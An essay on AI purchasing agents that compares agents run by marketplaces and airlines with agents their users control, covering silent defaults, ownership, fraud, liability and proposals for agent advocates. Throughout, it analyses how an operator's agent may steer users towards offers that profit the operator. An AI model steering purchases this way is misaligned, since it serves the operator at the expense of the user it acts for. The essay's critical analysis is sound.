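# Platform-Owned and User-Owned Purchasing Agents, and the Demand for Agent Neutrality

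## Who runs a purchasing agent and what it decides unasked

A purchasing agent is AI software that selects and buys goods, or books travel, on a person's instruction. Marketplaces and airlines run some of these agents on their own sites. AI companies supply others that shop across many sellers' sites, and a user with some technical skill can run one at home. Because these companies make money in different ways, critics have begun to demand agent neutrality, which can mean equal access, equal ranking or both. Equal access means that a platform (the marketplace, airline or other seller's site where the purchase takes place) does not block or degrade agents it does not own. Equal ranking means that an agent does not favour an offer because its operator, the company that runs it, gains from the sale. Some would prefer a loyal agent, which acts for its user's interests even when that means treating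 sellers unequally.

All of these demands concern choices that a user has left to the agent, and an ordinary purchase contains a good many of them.

### The gaps in a simple request

Suppose someone in Paris tells an agent to book "a return flight to Lisbon on Friday, under €200". The request specifies the destination, the day of departure and the price limit. It leaves open the return date and the departure airport, which could be Charles de Gaulle, Orly or Beauvais, well outside the city. It also leaves open whether the fare includes a suitcase, whether the ticket is refundable, where the passenger sits, which airline to fly, which card to charge, and which seller to use, since an airline and an online travel agency may both offer the same seat.

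All of these points must be settled before the purchase goes through. Every ticket has a baggage allowance and a refund rule, even if the buyer never thought about them, and someone has to choose the airport. The agent could ask about each point, but answering eight questions saves the user little work compared with filling in the airline's form.

Longer instructions would help only up to a point. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, notes that people cannot state their preferences fully or consistently, and that an agent may misread what they do state. These problems should grow with the number of things a person cares about. Someone selling a house mostly trades price against speed, while someone buying one weighs commute, schools, size, age and much else, and so is harder to act for. Buying a cheap flight falls somewhere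 between the two. Price is the main concern, but a refund rule that is worthless to one traveller may be essential to another with a sick parent at home.

A silent default is a choice the agent makes on a point the user did not specify, without asking or telling them. If the agent asks "Orly or Beauvais?", the user decides and there is no default. If it picks Orly and mentions this before payment, it has used a default, but not a silent one. If the user once told it always to book an aisle seat, it is following an instruction when it books one, not using a default.

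An agent's bad choices vary in how much damage they do and how easy they are to notice. Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) relays a law firm's example of an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller flying to Naples, Italy. The traveller would soon notice that error, but a passenger who flies from Beauvais may never learn that a cheaper seat was on sale from Orly.

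An agent therefore has to learn when to act alone and when to defer to its user, which Shahidi and colleagues call meta-rationality. For the Lisbon flight, a sensible rule would be to ask about the return date, which the agent cannot guess, but perhaps not about the seat. Refundability is harder, because most people would not want to be asked about it, but the wrong choice can cost them the entire fare.

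Several current products rely on a check before payment. In Travel Weekly's *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES*, a reporter had Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, book a flight on Southwest's website. The agent selected the fare class and filled in the personal details, paused for confirmation because the reporter had asked it to, and then paid with the card on file in the reporter's Southwest account. OpenAI's payment feature for agents makes the pause compulsory, and users must review the merchant, items, total cost and card before they approve, according to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026), which relays Reuters.

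A confirmation screen should help the user catch an unwanted seller or a wrong card. It helps much less with flights the agent passed over, because a user who does not know that a slightly more expensive fare included a suitcase has no reason to refuse the one offered. With Amazon's auto-buy feature, the customer reviews the purchase only after it is made. According to Amazon, the assistant watches for a target price, buys with the customer's default card and address, and then sends a notice giving the customer 24 hours to cancel for free.

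### Four questions inside "ownership"

Phrases like "Amazon's agent" or "my agent" combine four facts about ownership: who supplies the agent, who sets its instructions, where it runs and stores its memory, and who pays for it. Different companies often fill these roles.

The maker of an agent's model is a poor guide to whose interests the agent serves, because the same company's models can power both a business's agent and a user's own. Virgin Atlantic's Concierge, an assistant on the airline's websites that helps guests plan and book, runs on OpenAI's technology, though Virgin Atlantic built it with the firm Tomoro. Amazon says its shopping assistant uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet alongside Amazon's own models. Shahidi and colleagues also use an agent powered by Anthropic as their example of one that a user brings to Amazon and Walmart.

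Silent defaults depend most directly on the agent's instructions. The operator writes standing instructions, which users rarely see, and these shape what the agent does when the user hasn't specified a choice. Users' control over these defaults varies by product. Kiến Thức's *OpenAI ra mắt dots trên nền GPT-6 Astra biết tự làm việc* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, agents that keep working inside ChatGPT without constant prompting, and that their users can write Custom Rules to permit or forbid particular actions. A rule such as "never buy a non-refundable ticket" would replace one silent default with the user's explicit instruction, provided that the user thinks of it beforehand. Amazon's customers can ask its assistant what it knows about them and correct it, but correcting a record of their pets and diet gives them less control. It may change what the agent looks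 for, but the operator still decides how the agent ranks what it finds.

Stored memory of a customer reduces how much an agent has to guess, so whoever holds that memory can best fill in what the customer leaves unsaid. Amazon combines what customers tell Alexa on an Echo speaker with what they browse and buy in its shop, so the assistant may already have the make of a customer's dishwasher on record when an error code appears. Dots work in the cloud on a virtual computer with its own browser, according to NewsBricks' *OpenAI Introduces Dots That Keep Working After You Log Off* (2026), but can also connect to the user's laptop with permission. In the Southwest test, Comet used a browser in which the reporter had already logged in, while the airline held the card details. A customer who leaves Amazon's assistant for another agent would presumably have to give the new one a lot of information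 again.

The agents also differ in who pays for them. Amazon's assistant is free to customers, but advertisers pay to appear in it, and their existing sponsored campaigns are automatically eligible to run in its conversations, according to Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026). Dots come with a paid ChatGPT subscription, and OpenAI charges no transaction fee at launch, according to Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card*. Shahidi and colleagues think it possible that agents, like search and social media, will become free to users and funded by advertisers once extra computing power no longer improves results much.

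An operator that charges users a subscription may also earn income from sellers. That income gives it a motive for steering, which means directing a user towards an offer because it pays the operator more. The details left open in the Lisbon request give the operator room to steer, because the options differ in fare and commission.

### Bring-your-own and bowling-shoe agents

Shahidi and colleagues reduce these questions to two types of ownership. A bowling-shoe agent comes from the platform that hosts the transaction, like shoes rented at a bowling alley. A bring-your-own agent carries the user's instructions and data from site to site. Platforms do not dictate its programming and see only what the agent explicitly shares of it. They also divide each type by breadth into horizontal agents, which are generalists, and vertical agents, which specialise in a field such as travel or in one platform's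 workflow.

| Type of agent | What it is | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring-your-own, general | Under the user's control; carries memory and preferences across sites through public interfaces | Portable; strong alignment with the user; privacy; can compare platforms | Platforms may throttle or degrade its access; weaker data and tools; costs of set-up, subscription and computing |
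| Bring-your-own, specialised | Under the user's control; a third party's specialist that works across competing platforms in one field | Does its task better than a generalist; keeps its alignment with the user; reusable across the field | No privileged integration; must keep up with each platform's interfaces and policies; little use outside the field |
| Bowling-shoe, general | The platform's generalist, built into an operating system, app or site | Little effort for the user; fast and reliable; access to the platform's own features | Hard to take elsewhere; risk of steering and of favouring the platform's own offers; lock-in; hard to inspect |
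| Bowling-shoe, specialised | The platform's specialist, tied closely to its tools, policies and data | Best performance on its own platform; richest functions in the field; full control of the experience for the platform | Highest degree of steering and lock-in; least transparent; the platform discourages moving elsewhere |

These entries are based on reasoning about incentives, not measurement. One is nearly circular, since an agent defined as user-controlled will naturally score well on alignment with the user, and the accompanying text softens the claim to "perfect (or at least better)" alignment. Another entry, full control of the experience, is an advantage for the platform but not obviously for shoppers. One of the five authors, Andrey Fradkin, worked for Amazon at the time of writing, which the chapter discloses along with a statement that the views are the authors' own. There is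 little sign that Amazon influenced the result, since the cells for platform-run agents carry the strongest warnings about steering.

LaMontagne's popular restatement, *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, contrasts a bring-your-own agent, which the user owns and configures, with a platform's agent, which may never mention a competitor's product even when it suits the buyer better. Shahidi tells LaMontagne that both arrangements are technically feasible and that firms and regulators will determine which one emerges.

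However, two types are too few for comparing actual products. A bowling-shoe agent is a platform-owned agent, one run by the platform where the purchase takes place. "Bring-your-own" covers two further types. An independent agent comes from a company other than the platform, and that company may have commercial interests of its own. A user-owned agent is an independent agent whose user can rewrite its instructions, control what it remembers and swap it for another. The Anthropic-powered agent in the chapter's example is certainly independent, but it is user-owned only if its user has all three kinds of control. Calling it "bring-your-own" assumes that the user does.

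An assistant built into a phone's operating system also fits its category imperfectly. The table classes it as a bowling-shoe agent, but when it buys a ticket on an airline's website, the phone company does not own the platform, so the agent is independent for that purchase.

### Products in late 2026

Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, called Rufus until 13 May 2026, answers questions, fills carts and schedules routine purchases in Amazon's own shop. There it is clearly a platform-owned agent. According to Amazon, the agent's Buy for Me feature also completes purchases at other retailers, using the customer's primary address and credit card. In those purchases the platform is the other retailer's site, and Amazon's agent is an independent agent with a large commercial interest. "Platform-owned" and "independent" describe an agent's position in a given purchase, so both terms can apply to the same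 product.

Most airlines' assistants do less. Virgin Atlantic's Concierge recommends flights and holidays on the airline's own sites. Delta describes the beta version of its Delta Concierge as a deliberately limited service for answering travel questions and tracking flights and bags, so it hardly counts as a purchasing agent yet. Virgin also has an app inside ChatGPT, which Virgin Atlantic (2026) announced in April. Customers can search for flights there in everyday language, and the app then sends them to the airline's website or mobile app to book. According to OAG's *June 2026* (2026), the options come from Virgin's own network. A customer using an independent company's product can therefore be shown only one airline's flights.

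ChatGPT's own agents, called Dots, gained a way to pay on 13 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that hides card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. It was at first available only to Pro subscribers in the United States. Dots have since become available on the cheaper Plus plan and in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, according to The Geek's *OpenAI открыла доступ к персональному ИИ-агенту Dots подписчикам ChatGPT Plus*. OpenAI eventually wants to let users approve purchases in advance, within spending limits and product categories, Khaama Press reports. Business Today describes spending limits as already available, which seems to be a mistake. If advance approval arrives, silent defaults will matter more, because nobody will be watching when the agent pays.

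Kiến Thức, summarizing PCWorld, reports that Google's Gemini Spark helps users book flights, while Meta's Muse leans towards shopping. Perplexity's Comet works through a browser with the user's own logins. LaMontagne notes that in March a California judge temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping tool from Amazon. All three are independent agents on other sellers' sites. Dots' Custom Rules provide some of the controls of a user-owned agent, but Dots still run on a service that OpenAI operates and can change.

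A self-hosted agent, which a person installs on their own computer, comes closest to full user ownership. It can keep its instructions and memory in files the user can read, edit and copy. But it usually uses a model supplied by a company, so the user has to pay that company and accept the model's tendencies.

Purchasing agents still account for a small share of shopping. Muse has over 10 million users, but DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*.

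Travel marketplaces belong in a separate category because their agents do a different job from an airline's. Lola, an assistant backed by Booking.com, offers live prices and direct booking through outside partners such as SeatGeek and GetYourGuide and through Booking's own brands, including KAYAK, Priceline and Agoda. It is free, with paid plans at $5 and $25 a month that add discounts and other benefits, Engadget reports. Agoda's own assistant draws on more than six million places to stay, flights, tours and other travel products and remembers the user's preferences as a plan develops, according to *Agoda Now Has An AI Assistant To Help Travellers With Bookings*.

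Someone who gives the Lisbon request to an airline's agent has knowingly chosen the airline and the seller by going to that site. The agent still has to choose the departure time, fare class, suitcase option and seat, and it can do so in the airline's favour. A marketplace's agent must also rank competing airlines' offers, and that ranking is itself a default. The user can see which flight comes first but usually can't tell why.

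## The case for agents run by marketplaces and airlines

Companies that run platform-owned agents argue that these agents serve shoppers better than outside agents do. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has made this argument to investors several times. He says shoppers want a wide selection, low prices, fast delivery and a retailer they can trust to look after them. According to Retail Brew (2026), he grants that general-purpose agents are fairly good at gathering a selection, but he thinks retailers are much better at all four.

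In October 2025, Andy Jassy said that outside agents had no shopping history to draw on, frequently gave the wrong delivery estimate and often gave the wrong price, according to CX Dive. He was still making most of these complaints the following April, despite rapid progress in AI, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Says Rufus Gives It an Edge in Agentic Commerce Race*. These are a competitor's claims, not test results, and Jassy told Jessica Lessin of The Information in *My Interview With Andy Jassy* that he expects outside agents to improve.

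A lasting case for platform-owned agents must therefore rest on information and powers that outsiders lack. A platform could share some of these through an open interface, which lets any authorised agent query its systems directly.

### Live data and purchase history

A platform's agent can read the seller's records of price, stock and delivery times. This matters for the Lisbon flight, because the last cheap seat may sell while the agent is still comparing fares. An outside agent may rely on a web page, or an old copy of one, and miss the sale.

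An open interface could close most of this gap. Booking.com's Lola already shows live prices from outside partners, and airlines have long supplied fares and seat availability to online travel agencies. Modern Retail's *Amazon CEO expects to ‘find ways’ to partner with third-party AI shopping* (2025) cites a report that Amazon was exploring ways to give outside agents accurate prices, stock and delivery details. Amazon had also changed its site's code to keep AI bots out, so it may have caused some of the errors Jassy complains about.

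Purchase history is harder to share. Customers can give another agent access to their own accounts, but Amazon also learns from the purchases and returns of millions of other people. If buyers of a certain shoe keep exchanging it for a larger size, Amazon's agent could suggest the larger size to the next customer, even if that customer's own history shows no sign of the problem. An interface could pass on a "runs small" warning without the underlying data, but Amazon would have little reason to offer it to a competitor.

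### Accounts and fraud

A platform's agent works inside the customer's existing account, while an outside agent usually needs the customer's login. When Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September 2026, it complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store login details, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Meta says Muse uses credentials from secure storage without seeing them and asks users before taking sensitive actions. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* reports that Muse also pays with a single-use card.

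These precautions may not be enough. A security researcher found a flaw in Muse that let attackers into users' other apps, such as WhatsApp and email, according to TechRadar's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy says he isn't worried about 'still not great'* (2026). An attacker who breaks into an agent can do more damage if the agent has access to many accounts than if it works in only one shop.

Fraud control gives platforms another reason for caution. They can compare an order with the customer's usual device, location and habits, but an agent that orders from a data centre removes many of those clues. CX Network reports that eBay, which bars unauthorised agents, says its rules keep interactions "predictable and safe" and let it apply safeguards and usage limits. Amazon has argued in court that traffic from AI agents forces it to filter out fraudulent ad views before it charges advertisers, according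 to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* (2026).

However, a platform can control fraud without owning the agent. It needs to know which agent is placing the order, which customer the agent is acting for and what that customer has allowed. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that websites may need connections built for agents, which would check an agent's identity, limit how often it sends requests, and state prices and permissions in a form software can read. EMARKETER's *eBay's agent ban signals the next battle in agentic commerce* explains that eBay already admits some agents it has approved in advance. eBay evidently considers outside agents safe enough under the right conditions.

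Amazon says that its Buy for Me identifies itself on other retailers' sites and that brands can opt out. In its statement about Perplexity's Comet, Amazon argued that outside agents should likewise operate openly and respect a seller's decision not to take part, as online travel agencies do with airlines. The comparison with travel agencies supports a seller's right to set conditions, but it weakens any claim that only the seller's own agent can handle purchases.

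### Refunds, rebooking and liability

The best argument for platform-run agents concerns purchases that go wrong. The seller that took the money can refund it, and the airline that cancelled a flight controls the seats on the next one. An outside agent can request a refund or another flight, but it can't grant either.

If the airline cancels the Friday flight to Lisbon, its own agent could learn of the cancellation at once, hold a seat on a later flight, waive the change fee and move the passenger's suitcase before an outside agent had processed the cancellation email. This is still mostly a prospect, at least at Delta, whose Concierge is in limited beta. An airline could also give outside agents most of the same abilities through an interface that listed available flights and accepted the passenger's choice. The airline would still decide on exceptions, such as a free hotel room that the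 rules don't require.

But the company that owes the remedy also has to pay for it. European Union rules require an airline that cancels a flight from Paris to offer a choice between a refund and another way to reach the destination. An airline's agent might present the airline's own Saturday flight as the obvious solution even when a competitor has a seat on Friday evening, and the passenger might never know about the quicker option.

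Liability is simpler when the platform runs the agent. If an independent agent books the wrong hotel, the user may have to deal with the agent's operator, the company that supplied its model and the hotel, each of which can blame another. With a platform-owned agent, the same firm gives the advice and takes the booking. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The chatbot only gave information, but the same reasoning seems to apply more strongly to an agent that takes payment.

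Running an agent exposes a platform to claims that it could otherwise avoid. Shahidi and colleagues count lower liability among the benefits to a platform of letting customers bring their own agents. An open interface can't reproduce the platform's liability, because liability comes from law or contract. An independent operator could take on similar liability by promising to pay for its agent's mistakes, which would remove much of the advantage of platform-run agents.

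Liability does little about silent defaults. The passenger in British Columbia could complain about a false statement, but someone whose agent picked a slightly worse fare that was legal and accurately described has no claim to bring to a tribunal, whoever ran the agent.

### Who pays, and when reputation protects the user

Agents cost money to run, and platforms have ways to pay for them without charging the user. Amazon took $19.6 billion in advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to AdExchanger's *Unrealized AI Investments Drag Amazon’s Income* (2026), and it also earns fees from marketplace sellers. Shahidi and colleagues note that operators could instead bundle a free agent with a paid product or service, such as a phone or delivery. Amazon could do this with its Prime membership. Jassy says that shoppers who try Alexa+, the company's newer assistant, join Prime at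 nearly 25% higher rates, CX Dive (2026) reports. Membership fees are a better way to fund an agent for users than advertising, because dissatisfied members can cancel. With advertising, users may still pay indirectly, since sellers may raise their prices to cover what they spend on ads.

This also explains why Jassy told Lessin that partnerships would need the right "value exchange" between agents and retailers. An agent that buys without looking at advertisements uses the shop without adding to its advertising income. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) points out that Amazon would also lose sales if agents took their users elsewhere. Amazon therefore has a strong interest in the conclusion it argues for, although that doesn't make the argument wrong.

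Defenders of platform-owned agents can also argue that people choose them freely because they save effort. Jassy says that shopping through an outside agent is no more convenient than going to the retailer directly, and that few customers do much of it yet. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that over a quarter of Muse's users had shopped with it, according to Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse*. Amazon's customers can't show that they prefer its agent to Muse while Amazon blocks Muse. A preference for convenience also isn't evidence of good purchases, because Shahidi and colleagues expect people to accept decisions of similar or even lower quality if an agent makes them with much less effort.

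The remaining protection is reputation, because a platform that steers too hard should lose customers. Shahidi and colleagues accept that doubts about whose side an agent is on may reduce demand for it. But steering is still profitable when *g* is greater than *p* × *L*, where *g* is the extra profit from steering one purchase, *p* is the chance that the customer notices and leaves as a result, and *L* is the future profit the platform would then lose.

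Suppose a customer who buys coffee every week is worth €100 in future profit to a platform. If steering her to another brand earns the platform €2, it loses money on average once the chance of driving her away exceeds 2%. The platform should be careful, because she drinks the coffee and knows what it used to cost, so she can notice a worse or more expensive brand. A traveller who books one hotel on a site he will hardly use again may be worth only €10 in future profit, so steering him for the same €2 is profitable if the chance of losing him is below 20%.

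A large marketplace has more to lose than this second example suggests, because somebody who buys one mattress a decade may buy batteries and shampoo every month. Amazon could lose those later orders over a bad mattress. This is an advantage over a shop that sells only mattresses, but only if the customer blames the agent for the bad purchase and has somewhere else to shop.

Frequent purchases don't help if customers can't see the loss, as with the cheaper seat from Orly. Such losses can persist, as they do in the mobile phone contracts that Shahidi and colleagues cite. Many customers choose plans that suit their usage poorly, and phone companies profit from the mistake even though those customers pay a bill every month. Reputation should restrain an agent fairly well over late parcels and stale coffee, but much less over fares that customers never saw, unless outsiders test the agent and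 publish what they find.

### What the platforms' own figures show

Amazon regularly announces figures for its shopping assistant, and Walmart has given one for its own, Sparky. All of the figures below come from the companies' own statements, as reported by Fortune (2025), CX Dive (2026), PPC Land (2026), Mint and etailment's *Walmart* (2026).

| Announced | Platform's claim | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|
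| October 2025 | 250 million shoppers had used Amazon's assistant that year; they were 60% more likely to complete a purchase; Amazon expected over $10 billion a year in extra sales | Fortune |
| February 2026 | 300 million customers in 2025, about 60% more likely to complete a purchase; nearly $12 billion in extra annualised sales | CX Dive; PPC Land |
| July 2026 | Over 350 million customers in 12 months; US users spent 40% more per order than non-users | CX Dive |
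| October 2026 | Over 400 million customers in 12 months; US users spent 50% more per order than non-users | Mint |
| November 2026 | Sparky makes Walmart customers' baskets 40% larger on average | etailment |

These numbers show that many people have tried the assistants, but they are much weaker evidence of what the assistants do for them. Somebody who asks detailed questions about a dishwasher is probably closer to buying one than somebody idly browsing, and would have been more likely to buy even without an assistant. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Earnings Miss Wall Street Targets* (2026) similarly notes that Amazon gave no breakdown of the 50% figure, and that the figure doesn't show that the assistant causes the extra spending. Amazon describes the billions in sales as "incremental", meaning that they would not have happened otherwise. But according to *Amazon Says Rufus AI Shopping Assistant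 Is On Track to Add Over*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, the estimate rests on purchases in the seven days after a customer used the assistant, and some of those customers would surely have bought anyway.

Even if the assistants cause people to spend more, customers may not be better off. The extra spending could go toward batteries that a new toy needs or toward an unwanted second toy. An agent that advised a customer to keep her old dishwasher would serve her well but lower the conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a purchase. Return rates, complaints, and the price paid compared with the cheapest equivalent would better measure how well an agent had chosen. An independent test could compare a platform's agent with an outside one on these measures by giving both the same shopping tasks.

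From November 2025, Walmart offered about 200,000 products through OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let people buy without leaving ChatGPT. Walmart's Daniel Danker told WIRED that conversion was three times lower for these products than for those that sent the customer to Walmart's website, according to PPC Land (2026). This suggests that people prefer to pay on a retailer's own site, though the two groups contained different products, which may explain part of the gap. More importantly, both groups of shoppers started in ChatGPT, so the result doesn't show that a retailer's agent is better at choosing what they should buy.

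Walmart responded by planning to put its own agent, Sparky, inside ChatGPT. Customers could log in to their Walmart accounts there, bring their existing carts and pay through Walmart's own system, according to MarTech's *Walmart says ChatGPT checkout converted 3x worse than its own website*. They would start their search in ChatGPT but keep Walmart's records, checkout and customer service. Once Sparky takes over, however, Walmart's agent again fills in whatever the customer didn't specify.

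## The case for agents that users control

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) calls on AI researchers and developers to build agents that represent the user rather than a platform. The user controls such an agent, which the paper calls an agent advocate, and it acts only in the user's interests. It could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

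This definition combines control with loyalty, but a user can have one without the other. A user who writes all of an agent's instructions may still get a poor flight if the agent misreads them. Kapoor and colleagues mostly argue for control, and they expect loyalty to be easier to achieve when no company with its own interests stands between the agent and its user.

### Representatives and go-betweens

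The argument starts with three ways in which intermediaries differ, each a matter of degree. An intermediary may represent one party, as a lawyer does, or go back and forth between two, as a matchmaker does. It may advance its client's interests, its own, or someone else's. It may pass things along between the parties or decide what they can do with each other.

A large marketplace stands between buyers and sellers, takes a cut of their transactions and sets the rules. eBay, for example, forbids users from swapping contact details through its site and looks for those who try, because they could then trade elsewhere.

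An agent advocate would differ from a marketplace mainly in whose interests it serves, and much less in how far it shapes the purchase. If a traveller's own agent searches flights from Charles de Gaulle and Orly but not Beauvais, it has narrowed the choice just as a marketplace's agent might. User control doesn't remove such silent defaults, but it takes them away from a company that could profit by setting them against the user.

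### Why platforms have a head start

Kapoor and colleagues use "platform agent" for any agent that serves an established platform company or a company hoping to become one. They name OpenAI and xAI as examples of the second kind. ChatGPT's Dots could therefore be a platform agent in their sense, although it is an independent agent when it buys a ticket on an airline's site.

Advocates of user-controlled agents expect platform-owned agents to inherit the platforms' incentives while knowing far more about each user. Targeted advertising relies on statistical patterns, and most people ignore most advertisements. An agent that has handled someone's email, diary and shopping for years could tailor its persuasion to that one person. The same knowledge would also make it hard for that person to switch to another agent.

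People who let an agent shop for them also stop looking around for themselves. Today, a guest who liked an Airbnb flat can book the next stay directly with the owner, and a shopper can read about products elsewhere. Both take effort, which people use agents to avoid.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*, connect this argument to silent defaults. A platform can steer a user by picking its own product, or the more profitable option, at several steps of one purchase. Each choice may look reasonable even though together they favour the platform. Two of the paper's authors work at Huawei, which makes phones and would gain if agents moved from platforms' servers to people's devices.

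Platform companies are likely to build successful purchasing agents first because they already have the users, the data and billions in AI investment to earn back. They can also buy promising competitors. This forecast, based on platforms' past behavior, has held up fairly well since 2025. Amazon's assistant has hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI, Google and Meta supply some of the best-known outside agents. But the forecast also covers aspiring platforms, a category so wide that almost any successful agent company would fit it.

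The surveillance argument also needs a qualification, because user control determines who keeps the user's full profile but doesn't stop the agent from giving away parts of it. According to *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026), an agent that works across many sites has a fuller picture of its user than any single platform does, and platforms will try to reconstruct that picture from the agent's detailed requests. An airline can learn a good deal about a passenger from a request for a refundable fare, a wheelchair and a kosher meal. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the agent send only the minimum that a seller needs.

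### Models, standards and market rules

Kapoor and colleagues make three proposals, starting with the model that an agent runs on. A small company can rent one from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the supplier may later change its strategy. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, reduce that risk. However, several leading ones come from platform companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba, which may well use their licences to forbid agents that take revenue from their platforms. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want democracies to fund public models. They also want affordable computing power, because in 2025 they did not expect home devices to run a good enough agent for some time.

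They also propose open standards for interoperability and safety, which would depend on new infrastructure. Agents would carry credentials listing their model, their tools and the actions they can take. Each credential would also link the agent to a person or company accountable for its behaviour, probably through an anonymised identifier. Shared communication protocols would let agents from different makers deal with each other, so that no company could build a closed network. Users could then tell their agents to deal only with agents that hold credentials.

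Clearinghouses would sit between agents during a transaction, as payment networks sit between a shopper's bank and a shop's. They would watch for fraud, collusion and prompt injection, in which one agent slips hidden instructions to another, and give users a way to seek redress. Kapoor and colleagues don't think clearinghouses would turn into platforms, because a clearinghouse does one job while a platform bundles many. This isn't very reassuring, since card networks also do one main job and merchants have fought them over fees for decades.

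The last proposal is to regulate the market to prevent foreclosure, the practice of shutting out competitors. Regulators could forbid platforms from blocking agents on ordinary web pages, and perhaps require platforms to open direct interfaces to authorised agents. Governments could also apply existing data portability rules to agents, so that users can switch providers.

An economic model in *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) suggests that credentials and access rules work best together. If a platform may block any agent, users and agent makers invest too little, because the platform can wait until they have built something useful, then shut it out or demand a share. If users may send any agent, agent makers have too little reason to invest in safety, because other people bear part of the cost of fraud and overloaded servers. Zhang and Xu favour requiring platforms to admit certified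 agents while letting them refuse others. Their simulations use assumed values rather than data from real platforms, so they show how such a rule could help but not how much.

### Which objections the replies answer

Kapoor and colleagues consider the possibility that platform agents are better. They grant that platforms have more data, computing power and engineers, and stronger security practices, but argue that even some risk from platform agents is reason enough to promote agents that users control, as far as is feasible and safe.

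This doesn't answer the objection. A traveller who gives up instant rebooking to avoid being steered needs to know which matters more, and the paper doesn't compare the two. It also calls agent advocates with proper safeguards a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off, although it predicts that they would threaten platforms' dominance and redirect advertising revenue. A better reply would be that customers can use both kinds of agent. A traveller's own agent could choose the flight to Lisbon, and the airline's agent could handle a cancellation.

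Another objection is that sellers might keep platform agents in check by blocking them, as Amazon has since done with Meta's Muse. But a seller that can block a platform's agent can also block a user's own agent.

A harder problem is that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty. The position paper on recommender systems gives the example of someone who asks for "a reliable laptop for work". The agent might buy the cheapest one with decent reviews and ignore weight, looks and brand, which the person cared about but never mentioned. Kapoor and colleagues accept that agent advocates have this problem too, but their only response is to call for intervention. A credential could record that an agent had passed a loyalty test, but someone would first have to devise a good test.

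Still, this is a weak reason to prefer a platform's agent, which can misread a customer just as easily and may also have a motive to steer them. Experiments are needed to test whether independent agents choose better.

The companies that make user-side agents also need to make money, so they may start out loyal to users and later build platform agents of their own. Zhang and colleagues also worry that an agent's supplier could become the next gatekeeper, because it can set defaults and decide which services the agent finds. They say users must be able to inspect and override the agent's preferences, limit sensitive actions and switch suppliers without losing their stored memory.

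Open-weight models partly address this objection. A supplier can't alter a copy that a user has already downloaded, and a user who keeps the agent's memory can move it elsewhere. But Kapoor and colleagues assume that few people will build their own agents and that most will rely on small companies. Protecting those customers if a company stopped serving their interests would again require intervention, perhaps a legal duty of loyalty.

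Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed, and user-controlled agents could fail too. Kapoor and colleagues reasonably reply that a shopping agent can be useful to its first user because it works with existing shops, whereas a new social network is useless until other people join. A company can also build an agent without persuading the platforms to change anything. But both points hold only while shops give the agent access, so the reply depends on the market rules that Kapoor and colleagues propose.

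### Degrees of control

Kapoor and colleagues describe platform agents and agent advocates as two ends of a continuum. Existing products fall at several points along it.

| Arrangement | What the user controls | What a company still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Settings page of a platform's agent, such as Amazon's | Corrections to the facts it has stored | Its instructions, its model and how it ranks offers |
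| Subscription assistant with editable instructions, such as Dots | Rules on what the agent may and may not do | The underlying instructions, the model, the price and the terms |
| Open-source agent with a rented model | Instructions, memory and the choice of model supplier | The rented model, which its supplier can change or withdraw |
| Open-source agent with an open-weight model at home | All of the above, plus which version of the model to keep | How the model was trained, and whether a shop admits the agent |

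OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent for general tasks, can use either a rented model or one the user runs at home. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a paper on reducing agents' carbon emissions, describes how OpenClaw connects to different companies' models through adapters, so its user can replace GPT with Gemini and leave the rest of the agent largely unchanged. This alone makes it a user-owned agent, though the supplier of a rented model still receives whatever OpenClaw sends it, which may include the user's emails or travel dates.

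Users can close that gap by running the model on their own computers. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) explains how OpenClaw can send its requests to Ollama, a program that runs open-weight models locally. The user picks the model and decides whether and when to update it.

Some products run partly on the user's machine and partly in the cloud. Perplexity's Portable Computer starts every task locally and asks permission before sending a difficult step to the cloud, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia says 'local AI is here'*. The user controls where the data goes, but Perplexity still supplies the software.

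Zhang and colleagues concede that an agent running on the user's own machine still needs outside services for current prices, stock, booking and payment. The agent can make the final choice there, but only from the offers that sellers send it.

### What a home-run agent costs

A model has to fit in the computer's memory. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, fits within 32GB if the user limits how much text it handles at once, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*. The 64GB version of the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for running AI models, was due to go on sale in October 2026 from $4,999. Versions with 128GB cost roughly $7,000 to $9,000.

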